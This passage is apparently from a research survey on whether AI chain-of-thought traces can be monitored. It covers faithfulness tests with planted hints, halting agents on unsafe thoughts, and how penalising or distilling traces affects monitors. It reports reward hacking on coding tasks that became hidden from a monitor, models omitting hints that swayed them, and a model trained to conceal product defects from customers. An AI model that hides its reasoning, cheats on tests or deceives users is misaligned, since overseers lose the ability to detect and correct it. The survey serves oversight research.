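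All this follows from how the methods work, and the last part assumes that the agent writes down the options it actually considers. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn against taking that for granted. A trace that an overseer can see may not reflect the computation behind the answer, and a monitor may fail to use a trace that does.

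In one test, three OpenAI models judged analyses of security flaws in computer code. Although the judges saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, they assigned the right label to only 42% of one model's analyses. A judge that called every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, they marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. Two people who read the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material contained usable information.

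In the other test, a monitor identified the answers that a planted hint had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the trace may not have helped.

### Stopping an agent because of its plan

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent on actions together with the thoughts behind them. The agent moves through a simulated maze of nine rooms and follows instructions such as picking up a certain object. A hand-written program supplied a million demonstrations, and the researchers translated the program's internal plans into sentences like "open red door to explore", which served as the thoughts.

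One network writes a thought at each step. A second network reads the thought, the instruction and what the agent has seen, and chooses the action. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \Big[\,2\log p(\text{thought}_t\mid \text{past}) + \log p(\text{action}_t\mid \text{thought}_t,\text{past})\Big]$$

so the agent has to predict both the thought and the action that goes with it. It learned faster than an agent trained on actions alone, and its advantage grew in mazes that were less like the training ones.

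After training the agent, Hu and Clune defined certain behaviour as unsafe and halted the agent whenever its thoughts indicated that behaviour. They tested this with touching red objects, picking up balls, and even picking up the object the instruction asked for. In all three tests, halting the agent prevented almost all of the unsafe behaviour without further training.

The agent's thoughts also affected its actions. When the researchers replaced them with the solver's thoughts, the agent succeeded in nearly every maze, including the hardest. This is much better evidence than a plausible-looking trace, especially since the models trained on swapped maze logs found correct paths while writing logs unrelated to those paths.

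However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The solver's sentences described the plans that produced its actions, so the training data were faithful. Nobody knows whether a person's commentary or another model's trace is faithful in this way. The agent also learned purely by imitation, so no reward could have trained it to leave a plan out.

The thoughts were mostly plans to carry out, not options to weigh up. A monitor that halts an agent at the first mention of something unsafe would also halt one that mentions the idea in order to reject it. Search traces would therefore need a monitor that can tell the two apart. (This is an inference, since Hu and Clune didn't test such traces.)

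The thoughts also helped the researchers find a fault in their training method. At first, the agent learned to act only on the solver's perfect thoughts. In new mazes it switched back and forth between wrong plans, because it had never practised recovering from one. Gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training greatly improved its performance.

### Why hard problems push reasoning into the text

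Hu and Clune built their agent so that its actions would depend on written thoughts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why ordinary language models may also depend on written thoughts. The paper has about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK institute.

Korbak and colleagues base this on the limit described earlier. A network of fixed depth can do only so many dependent steps before it writes a token, so a longer calculation has to pass through the text. They think people can usually understand that text because models first learn to write from human language. They also expect the most dangerous behaviour, such as secretly planning sabotage, to need extended reasoning.

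Models also tend to write down reasoning that they could do internally. This tendency has helped researchers catch misbehaviour, but Korbak and colleagues trust it less than a limit on computation, which is harder for training to remove.

The argument from necessity applies to steps that later steps depend on, and a clean solution already contains those. It doesn't imply that a model must write down the options it rejects. In the Countdown puzzle, a network might discard 25 + 3 internally and write only the three steps that work. A dead end has to appear in the text only if it takes many steps to explore or if later reasoning uses its result, as when a Sudoku solver rules out a digit because guessing it led to a contradiction. The argument therefore supports training on written steps in general, but on dead ends only for some problems. This is also an inference from the argument, and researchers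 haven't measured it.

Models can also do more computation without writing it down than they once could. GPT-6 Astra can solve 40-minute mathematics problems without written working, as described earlier, so fewer tasks now force a model to write down its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider pattern that the institute found when it tested models before release. Taylor and colleagues add that some properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than the institute expected.

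The institute also explicitly told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that newer models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

The most common test of faithfulness resembles Maier's two-cord experiment, in which people found the solution after a hint and then didn't mention the hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

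Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights or otherwise described as open, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A language model classified each trace by whether it acknowledged the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

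R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. A second way of judging the same answers raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A single percentage from such a test is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general.

Young also counted words connected with the hints, such as "professor", separately in the reasoning traces and in the final answers. These are five of the models:

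| Model | Median trace length (tokens) | Trace judged to acknowledge the hint | Hint words in trace | Hint words in final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 951 | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |

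Across all 12 models, hint words appeared on average in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. The count doesn't establish this, because a trace can contain the word "professor" without stating that the professor's opinion determined the answer, and a short answer has less room for the word. Still, someone who read only gpt-oss-120b's final answers would have found no sign of the hints. A developer who trains a student on only such answers gives it examples in which the hint affects the answer but is never mentioned.

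The rate also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged information from an unauthorised source 79.4% of the time, but a supposed earlier answer of their own only 35.5% of the time. Some of that gap may be due to chance. Models switched answers after the earlier-answer hint only 650 times in nearly 6,000 attempts, while merely putting the wrong option first produced 186 switches. If many of the 650 switches would have happened without the hint, the models had no influence from it to acknowledge in those cases.

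A model can also easily hide the influence of a hint on a multiple-choice question, since following a hint takes no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that tests with such hints don't distinguish what a model has to write down from what it merely tends to write down. A low score is a stronger reason to worry about hidden simple influences than about hidden plans that need many steps.

### Does a longer trace reveal more?

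Search traces are longer than clean solutions, so it matters whether length itself helps an overseer. Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). They scored a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

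In one study, monitors generally did better when models reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasons at length can be as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly and easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. Reward training, at the scale examined, didn't lower monitorability much.

Comparisons between models look less encouraging. Young found no consistent relationship between length and acknowledgement, and Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. These results are compatible with Guan and colleagues' findings, because a given model may reveal more when it writes more, even if the model that writes the most doesn't reveal the most.

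Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested what happens when a developer shortens traces. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with rewards that favoured shorter reasoning, in 15 combinations of model, method and length target. To measure faithfulness, they had other models predict each model's answer to a related question, with and without its trace on the original one:

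$$\text{gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with trace}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

where *a* is the accuracy of the predictions. If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.3, about what the models scored before this training.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent, and no trace can make up for that. Before training, one model said that patients had diabetes whenever their glucose was at a diabetic level, and almost never otherwise. Afterwards, it also said so about half the time when glucose was slightly raised and a quarter of the time when it was normal. Its traces still described glucose as the main risk factor, so they had changed little but were less closely linked to its answers.

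Monitors could usually still detect when a user's opinion or a misleading remark had changed an answer. Acknowledging such an influence takes only a sentence, which can remain after a lot of shortening. Monitorability fell under very heavy compression, and the fall depended on how much shorter a model's traces had become, not on their final length. One method cut the traces of Qwen3-8B by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%. The length of a trace is therefore a poor guide to whether it contains the sentences an overseer needs.

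### What happens when training penalises thoughts

A developer who finds unwanted thoughts in a trace might train the model not to write them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), using a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. Penalising thoughts about cheating made those thoughts rarer and at first reduced some of the cheating. With enough of this training, though, the model went on cheating without showing the intention in its trace.

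*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a model had learned to pass the visible tests of a programming task under pressure from a monitor. The model cheated on 86.3% of tasks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others, so the model's trace had become worse than useless for detecting cheating.

They then tried to repair the damage with a reward that uses no monitor. For each question, the model writes several traces, each with an answer. The reward for trace $z_i$ and answer $o_i$ to question $x$ is, apart from an adjustment for the answer's length,

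$$\log p(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)$$

The reward is high when the answer is much more probable after its own trace than after the others. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 1. If the answer is equally probable after all four, the trace carries no information about it and the reward is 0. A second term discourages the model from changing what a given trace leads to, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code.

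After this training, the model cheated on 26.6% of tasks, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating. That is a large recovery, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

The method rewards a trace for information about the answer but not for information about rejected options, so a trace that leads straight to the answer could earn the full reward. Anwar and colleagues used the method to repair traces that another model had learned to shorten, and they measured success by the legibility and coverage scores that Emmons and colleagues proposed. Those scores also give full marks to a trace with no dead ends. The training can therefore recover much of what shortening removes without restoring a record of the options the model rejected.

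### What this means for the training text

Supervised fine-tuning makes a student more likely to write the teacher's text, including any unwanted thoughts in it, but doesn't reward the student for finding text that passes a monitor. This suggests that copying complete traces carries less risk of hidden reasoning than penalising thoughts does, though none of these experiments compares the two directly.

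The difference shrinks when a developer chooses which traces to copy. Suppose a model writes its own traces *z*, and the developer fine-tunes it only on those that pass a filter. If *R* is 1 for a trace that passes and 0 for one that fails, the first update moves the model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

which is also the direction of the simplest kind of reward training with *R* as the reward. A filter that drops every trace with a suspicious thought therefore puts the same pressure on the model as a reward for not writing such thoughts. A filter that checks only the answer doesn't act on the reasoning directly. The mathematics is standard, but whether filtering for acceptable thoughts hides as much as Baker and colleagues' penalty did is untested.

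Imitation can also pass on a teacher's omissions. Suppose a teacher gives an answer because of a hint but never mentions the hint in its trace. The loss then trains the student to give that answer after a trace that doesn't mention the hint. The student would learn to use hints without mentioning them, even though nobody penalised it for mentioning them. This is an inference too, and a developer could test it by planting hints, sorting the teacher's traces by whether they mention the hint, and training one student on each group.

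Anwar and colleagues provide direct evidence that training on text can make reasoning harder to monitor. Following other researchers' method, they trained gpt-oss-120b to conceal product defects from customers, and then trained it on documents describing a monitor. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning, and no reward was based on the reasoning trace. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations in which there was one, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials. After the repair training, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of such conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI also report that training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. They treat that ability as an imperfect sign of lower monitorability, but the finding matters for distillation, where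 all the reasoning in the training data comes from a model.

A student model may copy the look of a search without the process behind it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that distilled students reproduced their teachers' long traces but not how the teachers decided when to reason at length. An overseer who sees a student write "wait" and try something else can't assume that the first attempt influenced the second.

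Editing out dead ends could remove evidence that an overseer needs. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that summarising a trace may delete the doubts, returns and corrections that show how confident a model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this. In the failing-test example, the idea of changing the test contributes nothing to the repair, so an editor who wants shorter training texts would delete it first. An overseer would lose much less if the editor deleted a repeated arithmetic check. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results suggest that some shortening is harmless, but they used rewards to shorten traces and looked for influences on the answer. They didn't delete rejected options from training texts and test whether a monitor could still predict what the student would do.

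Human accounts have the advantage of being written in ordinary language. Korbak and colleagues worry that heavy reward training could make traces drift away from it, and training on more human text might slow that drift. But people leave out what they don't notice, as most of Maier's participants did with the moving cord, and they often explain a decision after making it. Hu and Clune warn that an agent trained on human thoughts could learn to give false but persuasive justifications. A student that copies such accounts may learn to settle on an answer before writing reasons for it, and an overseer reading those reasons would then have no chance to stop the decision.

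Nobody appears to have measured whether students pick up these habits from human recordings. A researcher could adapt Maier's method by planting hints while people think aloud, identifying which accounts leave out this known influence, and then training separate students on the accounts that mention the hint and those that don't.
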